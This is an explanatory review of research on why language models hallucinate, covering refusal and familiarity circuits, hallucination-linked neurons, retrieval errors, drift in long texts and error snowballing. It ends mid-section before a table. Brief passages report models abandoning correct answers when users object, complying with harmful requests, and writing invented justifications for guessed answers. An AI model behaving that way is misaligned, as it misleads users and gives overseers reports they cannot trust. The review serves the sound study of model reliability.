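Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal computation, suggests that models invent answers in two main ways. Sometimes the model lacks the fact, and the internal signals that should make it decline to answer are too weak or misfire. Other times it has stored the fact but retrieves a wrong one. The sentence it produces can look the same in both cases, and a confident tone doesn't show that the answer is well founded.

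### Looking inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and artificial neurons process it. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers often train a second program to break the activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or an apology.

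A feature that is active whenever a model invents an answer may not help cause the invention. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known account is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but a sport usually follows those words in ordinary text, so the model guessed one. When the prompt was instead a user's question about which sport he plays, the model apologised and declined to name one.

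The researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features, which work as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, whatever the question. They push the model towards opening with an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the push.
3. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
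4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

For Batkin, the third step never happens, so the apology wins.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

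The account also suggests how a model comes to invent an answer when its default is to decline. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who contributed to the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features seen in the Jordan question, even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers substantially suppressed those features, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. When they strengthened them in the Batson question, it invented a paper.

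The circuit therefore responds to whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the particular fact. This suggests that fabrication is a special risk with subjects that appear often in the training data but that the model has learned only partly.

These are case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues report no success rates. They had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

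### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

Similar features exist in openly available models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

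They then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell greatly when the model was altered so that it could no longer represent the unknown-entity feature. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

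The features also affect recall. When the model answers a question about a player, certain attention heads attend to the player's name and extract the relevant fact. They attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a famous name.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model and then used them to control the chat model. This suggests that post-training linked an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer, rather than building a separate mechanism.

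### When the signal to decline is too weak

Other models seem to lean towards answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, and questions about passages from which the needed information was missing. Just before the first word of each reply, they took the model's scores for every possible first token and calculated a margin:

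margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin correctly predicted whether it did in 97.6% of cases. It also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, the margin was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

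To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues identified the attention heads and neuron layers that most influenced the margin, typically about 5% of the total. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards refusing acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the second group up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even thousandfold amplification did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Amplifying the first group tenfold or more almost eliminated refusals of answerable ones.

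In very small models, beginning a refusal does not guarantee finishing one. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, changed the hidden state of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B just before it replied. The change could make every reply that would have been a fabrication open like a refusal, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the opening words of a refusal had the same success rate. In Gemma 2 2B, a strong change to the hidden state produced complete refusals 87% of the time, and a weaker one 30–40%. In Qwen, the opposite change turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact, so it affected whether the model answered and not the stored facts.

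Kazei also recorded when Qwen declined to answer without any intervention. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Qwen never declined any of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events and got about two-thirds of them wrong, so it doesn't seem to refuse by default. Until someone shows default refusal in other model families, it is best treated as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose post-training differed. The evidence for known-entity features is stronger, since two teams found them in different models by related methods.

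### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that were more active during hallucinations. They asked six open models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible.

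The classifiers used fewer than one in a thousand of each model's neurons. On new trivia questions, they identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on the models before post-training, which fits the theory that the errors begin in pretraining. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B.

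The researchers scaled the neurons' activity between zero and three times its normal level. As activity rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as the idea that cats have feathers), follow misleading passages, drop correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the request ahead of truth or safety. The trend was not smooth in every model. The researchers warn that simply suppressing the neurons is not an effective control, because it can make the model less useful.

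An independent test supports the detection result more than the idea of special neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with somewhat stricter labelling. Their classifiers detected hallucinations very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on general web questions. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma behaved much like others the method passed over, so the selection was partly arbitrary. No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

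Switching the neurons off did not make the answers more accurate either. Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have invented fewer answers and also given fewer correct ones. The effect was small. The signal seems to be spread over many overlapping neurons, of which the selected ones are a sample.

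### Missing facts and faulty retrieval

The studies so far mostly concern questions the model can't answer, but large models also make many errors on facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

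GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. In the leading models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

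The test for knowing a fact is strict, since a model fails if it gets even one of four questions wrong. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the storage figures don't extend to rarely recorded facts, such as a private person's birthday. Calderon and colleagues inferred what the models had stored from their answers, without examining their internal workings, so they could include commercial models.

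People make retrieval errors too. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from research on human readers. Many readers answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might retrieve the wrong fact. In one example, a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Both men were associated with the label, but Clapton was also associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton. The proposed reason is that it had learned a stronger link between Clapton and the label, which outweighed the clue that ruled him out.

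They describe each such link as a "key" that leads to an answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over the competing keys:

P(answer) = Σ P(key) × P(answer | key)

Suppose the wording of the question gives Clapton's key a weight of 70% and Stewart's 30%, and each key leads to its own answer with near certainty. The model will favour Clapton about 70% of the time, even though it would reliably reach Stewart through the other key. More facts would not help, but removing the distracting words from the question might.

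Tong and colleagues tested this with questions about scientists. Blanking out a single descriptive phrase often sharply changed the model's preference between two candidates. This happened with correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a strong association is not a fault in itself. But pairs of clues pulled towards opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of cases) than when it was right (13.7%).

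They also trained three models further on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often one of the facts appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models favoured the person linked to it, though the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the theory because the researchers controlled the frequency.

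They then sorted the errors into four kinds. The table gives each kind's share of the errors on a set of trivia questions, on all the scientist questions, and on the scientist questions for which a separate test had shown that the model had the necessary facts. A few errors fitted none of the four kinds.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Trivia | Scientists, all | Scientists, facts available |
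|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model lacks the fact | 37.4% | 43.0% | 14.6% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | 47.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Context distraction | A misleading association outweighs the right one | 11.2% | 34.7% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference | Rival answers are closely matched, so the result varies | 2.4% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

Tong and colleagues caution that the labels describe visible patterns of error, not their causes, and that the rules for assigning them differ between sets of questions. The last column supports this caution, because the procedure labelled 14.6% of errors there as missing knowledge even though the earlier test had found the knowledge. The rewording test that Kim and colleagues use has a similar weakness. A model that fails every rewording tried might still answer another correctly, so the failures cannot prove that it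 lacked access to the fact.

### Why tone is a poor guide

A model may sound sure even when it is guessing, because it learns its tone from examples, where answers are usually fluent and assertive. The internal signals described above may be present without affecting the wording. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature linked to uncertainty that was active before the model replied. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activation could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, although the model had answered both questions instead of declining. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

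The probabilities that a model gives its own words are not much better. Kazei found that Qwen gave its words an average probability of about 90% in correct answers and 86% in other replies, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its five highest-scoring fabrications averaged about 95%. These averages include every word of the reply, and most words are easy to predict from grammar and the question. Refusals also scored highly, because a model can give the wording of "I don't know" a high probability.

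A model's internal states may not always show that it is guessing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, argue that these states reflect how a model recalls something, not whether it is true. A false answer that comes from a strong association with the subject may therefore involve internal states similar to those behind a true one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) isolate cases where a model can answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the prompt is worded differently. Measures of uncertainty are likely to miss these errors.

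The strength of the internal signal also depends on the model. Kazei measured how much the hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer was correct, compared with predictions based on the question alone, which may already reveal that the topic is obscure. The improvement was about 3 percentage points or less for Qwen on the main set of questions, and 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two standard sets of trivia questions. One stage of Meta's post-training for Llama 3 taught models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, which may explain the difference. Programs that read internal signals can catch some errors that the wording conceals, but users of commercial chatbots can't run them because they don't have access to the model's internal workings.

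### From short answers to long documents

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with short answers, and many measured the model just before its first word, when it could still decline to answer. If a model is on page 20 of a 30-page report and reaches a date it does not have, refusing to answer would be an odd way to continue. It would need to leave the date out or mark it as uncertain mid-sentence, and none of these studies tested whether the same features control that choice.

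The Karpathy case suggests that in a report about a well-known company, the company's name may keep the known-entity features active while the model moves on to details it never learned. Testing this hypothesis would mean tracking those features through a long text, checking each claim, and intervening where the false ones begin. Gao and colleagues suggest that neuron signals could help locate false claims within longer responses, but they tested only short factual answers. Until researchers do this work, the circuits explain how a model can begin an answer it should have declined, but not whether its errors become more common as a text goes on.

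## Why accuracy falls as a single text gets longer

In most models tested, the first claims in a factual text are more accurate than later ones. Much of the difference appears within the first few sentences. The best-supported explanation is that a model starts with the facts it has learned best and then has to add details it has learned less well. Most of the evidence comes from one-page biographies and summaries of a few pages, written by models released in 2023 and 2024.

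### Measuring drift

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern properly, in *Know When To Stop* (2024). They called it semantic drift, meaning that a text starts with mostly correct claims and continues with mostly false ones. They had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people from memory. The chat version of the same model then split each biography into claims, about 44 on average, and checked them against Wikipedia.

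To score a biography, the researchers tried every place where it could be split in two:

drift score = highest value, over all splits, of ½ × (share of claims before the split that are supported + share of claims after it that are unsupported)

In the worked example, the best split comes after the eighth claim. The share of supported claims before the split is 0.88, and the share of unsupported claims after it is 0.78. The drift score is the average of the two, 0.83, because no other split gives a higher average. A text in which every supported claim came before every unsupported one would score 1.

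The 500 biographies scored 0.78 on average. The researchers read some of the high-scoring ones and found three kinds of drift:

- **Repetition.** The model gets stuck in a loop. Its biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand ends by calling her a former Miss Thailand, a former Miss Universe and a former Miss World.
- **Making up information.** The model gets a general fact right, such as the person's occupation, and invents the rest. It correctly called Steve Cummins a rugby league player, then gave him a career at famous clubs.
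- **Plausible information.** The model writes a long and mostly good biography, then adds details near the end that belong to someone else or are only nearly true.

The example of plausible drift is a biography of Matthew Perry, the actor who played Chandler in *Friends*. It ends by saying that he studied at the University of Southern California and belonged to the Sigma Chi fraternity. Perry had only intended to enrol at that university. The same wording about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page, and another man, Phil Perry, was in Sigma Chi. A reader would have to look up Perry's education to find this error, whereas the loop of beauty titles is obvious from the text itself.

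### Why the drift score needs a chance baseline

The six other models in the main comparison all had average drift scores between 0.77 and 0.79, even though one of them, Falcon 7B, got 25% of its claims right and another, GPT-4, got 54%. Because such different models scored so similarly, it is unclear how much of the score is due to chance.

A text with no clear order scores much higher than the 0.5 that Spataru and colleagues expected, because the score always uses the split that gives the best result. Take a biography with 45 claims, of which 20 are true, which is close to the average for Llama 2 70B. If the first claim is true, a split straight after it gives 1 for the part before and 25/44, or 0.57, for the part after. The average is 0.78, so one true opening claim is enough to match the reported result. If the last claim is false, a split just before it gives 0.73. When the 45 claims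 are shuffled at random, the first is true, the last is false, or both, about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers checked in two ways whether high scores could be due to chance. First, they took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, and shuffled the true and false labels 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original order. Second, they required at least three claims on each side of the split, so that one lucky opening claim could not produce a high score by itself, and 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. Real drift therefore seems to occur in about two out of five biographies. The shuffling test covered only the high scorers, so it doesn't show how far the average of 0.78 is above chance.

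Drift also starts early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first 10% of claims, or roughly the first four or five. Fewer than 7% of the biographies had ten correct claims before the first false one. The scoring produces some of these early splits, because a very short run of claims is the easiest to get entirely right by luck. But the early peak remained when the researchers required several claims on each side of the split.

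When Spataru and colleagues cut every biography at its best split, they removed most of the errors, and the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 82%. But the cut also removed 58% of the true claims. By these averages, about a third of the claims after the split were true.

### Summaries of long documents

Llama 2 wrote those biographies from memory. A model summarising a document has the facts in its input, so it shouldn't run out of them in the same way, but some summaries still become less faithful towards the end.

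Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The models summarised documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the longer summaries ran to as much as 30% of the length of the source. The researchers scored faithfulness as follows:

1. A language model split each sentence of the summary into claims.
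2. Another program compared each claim with every sentence of the source and estimated how strongly that sentence implied the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Each claim kept its highest score.
4. The researchers divided the summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

The table gives some of the results for Wikipedia articles. The last two rows come from a separate test of remedies.

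| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 5,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 7,000 tokens | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 7,000 tokens, summarised in chunks | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

For Llama 3.1, the last fifth of the summary had the lowest score, or tied for it, at all eight source lengths. The model also did worse at the end when it summarised scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. Mistral's first fifth usually scored lowest, and at four of the eight lengths its last fifth scored higher than the average of the other four fifths. At 8,000 tokens, however, its score fell from 0.89 in the fourth fifth to 0.81 in the last. Mistral is about the same size as Llama, so a model of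 that size can write long summaries with little or no drift.

The scores in the table are not hallucination rates. When GPT-4 judged whole sentences of Llama's long summaries, it rated 79–87% of them faithful, well above most of the scores. One reason may be that the scoring program compares each claim with one source sentence at a time, so a faithful claim that combines two source sentences can get a low score. This scoring penalizes a model for ending its summary by drawing the document together.

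Yang and colleagues considered whether all summaries get less faithful towards the end, since writers usually put the most important points first. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles with ones written by people. Faithfulness in the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while in Llama's it fell below 0.6. So not all summaries get less faithful towards the end. The comparison does less to rule out the scoring problem, because the human writers may have ended with a different kind of sentence from Llama's.

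The researchers also measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each part of the preceding text. Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the final sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral put about equal attention on all three. Yang and colleagues infer that models become more likely to hallucinate as they rely more on what they have already written and less on the source. This evidence is correlational and rests mainly on the contrast between two models. Making the model attend to only part of its input reduced the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10 points to 7, which weakly supports the idea.

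Splitting the source into chunks, having the model summarise each one separately, and merging the results worked better. The gap fell from 10 points to 2, mostly because the last fifth improved from 0.64 to 0.75. By contrast, a technique for keeping the model's wording closer to the source raised the scores of the first four parts but left the last at 0.64. The researchers regard chunking as only a partial solution, because it replaces one long piece of writing with several short ones. The model still can't write a long summary directly from a long source without accuracy falling at the end.

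### The same biography at five lengths

The beginning and end of a text differ in subject as well as position. A biography usually opens with the person's name, birth date and occupation, which are easy to get right. To separate the effect of length from that of subject, researchers can ask a model for biographies of the same person at several lengths.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. A program split each biography into claims and compared them with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search for any claim the page did not support. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human checkers on 89% of a sample of 786 claims.

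Factual precision, the share of claims with outside support, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

A fall of four percentage points sounds small, but the figure for 500 words includes the accurate opening. Suppose that the first 100 words are as accurate in the long version as in the short one, and that claims are spread evenly through the text. The precision of the other 400 words is then

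(500 × 90.5% − 100 × 94.5%) / 400 = 89.5%

The error rate nearly doubles, from 5.5% in the first 100 words to 10.5% in the added words. By the same calculation, it rises from 1.9% to 3.4% for the other subjects.

The figure for 200 words makes it possible to locate the fall more closely:

| Part of the biography | Estimated precision | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% | 5.5% |
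| Words 101 to 200 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 89.4% | 10.6% |

On these assumptions, nearly all of the drop in accuracy happens in the second hundred words. A biography with 12 claims per 100 words would have one error every 150 words at first and one every 80 words after that drop.

The weak point is the assumption that the long version starts with the short one. GPT-4o writes each version afresh, so the openings differ. If the opening of a 500-word biography is less accurate than a 100-word biography, the rest of it must be more accurate than the table suggests. In another test, Zhao and colleagues report the precision of biographies by sentence, which doesn't depend on this assumption. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. The error rate was therefore about three times as high in later sentences as in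 the first, and most of the increase had occurred by the second.

### Three explanations for the fall

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. In error propagation, an earlier error makes later ones more likely. In the long-context explanation, accuracy falls because the model has to take account of more and more preceding text. In facts exhaustion, the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and must then add less reliable details.

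They tested error propagation in two ways. First, they marked each claim in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, and calculated the correlation between claims that were k places apart:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark for claim t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. A value of 0 would mean that an error at one point doesn't help predict whether a claim k places later is wrong. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. The 0.1 may not mean that one error caused the next, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and concern the same obscure event.

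The other test was an experiment in which the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. They then had GPT-4o continue from both the original sentence and the altered one.

| Start of the biography | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
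| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The altered sentences still scored 83%, presumably because most of their claims remained true, such as that Ford was an American actor. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. This is good evidence that this kind of error doesn't lead to others, but a wrong birth date has little bearing on which films someone made. A false premise that later sentences depend on could cause more errors.

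To test the long-context explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o write two sections about a person. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from about 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career and was always about 200 words. When the first section covered early life, precision in the career section was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after a long one. When it covered personal life, the figures were 92.5% and 92.8%. So the amount of preceding text made almost no difference, at least up to 500 words.

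The test of facts exhaustion kept each answer the same length but varied how much the model had to write on each topic. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word texts that each covered both topics equally, in opposite orders. Both conditions produced 800 words, half on each topic. Precision was 86.0% when each text covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Across all three pairs of topics tested, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when each text covered both topics.

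This is the strongest evidence for facts exhaustion, because neither the length of the answers nor the choice of topics can explain the difference. But the effect is modest. When the model had less to write on each topic, the error rate for early life and career fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, so most of the errors remained.

The word "exhaustion" may also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4o, so they inferred which facts it had stored from what it wrote. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts in their test but often failed to recall the rarer ones. Later details could therefore be facts that a model has stored but can't easily retrieve. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits this account. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court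 in 2009, which the checks did not support. In the 100-word version, it dated his time in that post from February 2010, so it had not run out of dates for the appointment.

In other cases there may be no public record of the facts needed, such as 400 words' worth of detail about a minor judge's childhood. A model that must write that much anyway can write vague sentences that are true, or specific ones that it has made up.

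In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), several models rewrote doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original reply was under 200 characters, the edited version contained between 1.45 and 1.9 times as many facts. When it was over 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short replies than on long ones. Mistral's was 65% on short replies and 88% on long ones. Gemini's stayed between 90% and 95% at every length, although it also added material to the short replies. These findings support the idea that models invent details when they have too little to work with, but Gemini's results show that a model can expand a short text without becoming less accurate.

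### When errors move towards the start

If length itself caused the errors, they should stay near the end whatever the model was writing about. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this with three models that describe images: LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They gave the models 500 photographs and recorded where each description mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, as a fraction of the description's length from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The invented objects were concentrated towards the end, as the results for biographies would suggest.

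The researchers then cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe. In another test, they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked the models for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both tests, and the more description the researchers added to the prompt, the earlier they appeared.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that length is not the underlying cause. They propose that models tend to produce complete descriptions without repetition, so a model that has mentioned everything it recognised starts to extrapolate. This is close to facts exhaustion, with visible objects in place of remembered facts. It also explains why the invented objects were so predictable. The researchers used five different prompts for each photograph, and about 70% of the invented objects they counted appeared in more than one of the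 five descriptions, probably because one would expect them in such a scene.

The position measure can't show whether a model invents fewer objects at the end of a description. If a cropped photograph leads the model to invent objects throughout, their average position will move towards the middle, even if there are as many as before at the end. Whether or not the number at the end changes, the opening becomes less reliable when there is little to describe. By analogy, a biography of an obscure person may go wrong in its first paragraph. There is some evidence of this in the Llama 2 biographies, where the drift scores for rare subjects fell into a high group and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model either got a few facts right before drifting or mixed true and false claims from the start.

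Running out of facts may not be the only cause in image descriptions. *NoLan* (2026) reports that as a model writes, its words depend less on the picture, which resembles the shift of attention in Llama's summaries. But the trend was uneven over the 13 token positions examined, and the researchers estimated hallucination risk from the model's probabilities instead of counting invented objects.

### Evidence from newer models

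No one appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) is the closest study. It tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that have one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, working out the output of a computer program, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G). A program can mark every item in the answer without a human or a second model. Across the tasks, the models were more accurate early in their answers than late.

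Facts exhaustion can't explain this result, because the DNA task needs only one rule, which applies equally to every letter, yet the models averaged only 38% on it. Amit and colleagues used this task to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. They altered some of the items that a model had already written, had it write the next item again, and compared the results. Earlier errors strongly affected later accuracy, whereas Zhao and colleagues found only a weak effect in biographies. Length also lowered accuracy on its own, but 95% of that drop occurred within about 67 items. This resembles the early fall in accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies, although a letter of DNA is very different from a claim about a person.

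The scoring method probably makes the overall decline look steeper. It compares answers with the correct sequence position by position, so if a model leaves out one letter, most of the letters after it count as wrong even if the model replaced each one correctly. When Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving method that realigns the two sequences, the results changed for some tasks. They keep the strict method because they consider it more realistic, even though leaving out one letter is only one mistake.

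An earlier study, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), used real facts but smaller models. It tested 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics from Wikipedia, with five factual questions about one topic in each prompt. Accuracy fell steadily, from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The prompt fixed the questions, so the drop can't be due to the models giving their best-known facts first. However, another model had written the questions from Wikipedia articles, which tend to begin with the best-known facts, so the later questions may have been harder. Nearly all the models did better when they answered the same questions one at a time, which suggests that combining the questions lowered accuracy.

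Studies of long fiction found no general decline in consistency. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer consistency errors, relative to length, in stories four times as long. These results fit facts exhaustion, because a fiction writer can't run out of true facts. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that length alone makes texts less accurate, particularly since a longer story contains more earlier details to contradict.

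To measure how length affects accuracy, researchers have to vary it within one model, as Zhao and colleagues did. Comparisons between models can suggest that longer answers are more accurate. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal questions were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This is probably because more capable models tend to write more, and much of the extra length was headings, background and undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-best results with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320.

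GPT-4o's career sections were equally accurate whether they followed 100 words of text or 500, which suggests that a new topic gives the model more well-known facts to use. In a thirty-page report, errors might therefore be more common towards the end of each section and in sections on poorly documented subjects, rather than increasing steadily from the first page to the last. This prediction is untested because the studies of factual writing only cover texts of up to a few pages.

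## How one error leads to others in an answer, a conversation or an agent's task

A language model's mistakes stay in its context and influence what it writes next. The context includes the model's earlier replies in a conversation, or a record of its earlier actions in an agent's task, such as running commands or searching the web. A later step may reuse a wrong value, as when a forecast starts from a wrong sales figure. The model may also invent facts to support an earlier mistake, or make unrelated mistakes because its context already contains many errors.

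Training gives models little practice at correcting themselves, because most of the text they learn from is finished writing, without the author's false starts. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues gave the best-known early account of how one error produces another. In the 2024 version, they suggest that learning from finished text biases a model towards treating whatever it has already written as correct. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the effect as one of association, in which repeated wrong answers in the context strengthen the link between the question and the false answer.

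### Inventing support for a wrong answer

When Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call this snowballing, because the first error led to a second that the model would not have made otherwise.

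"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested models on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain university, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Testing whether a large number is prime or tracing a route takes more steps than a model can carry out while computing a single token. Yet GPT-3.5 gave "Yes" or "No" as its first token 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. The models were in effect guessing, and then wrote an explanation to fit the guess.

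The researchers took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. The table gives averages over the three sets.

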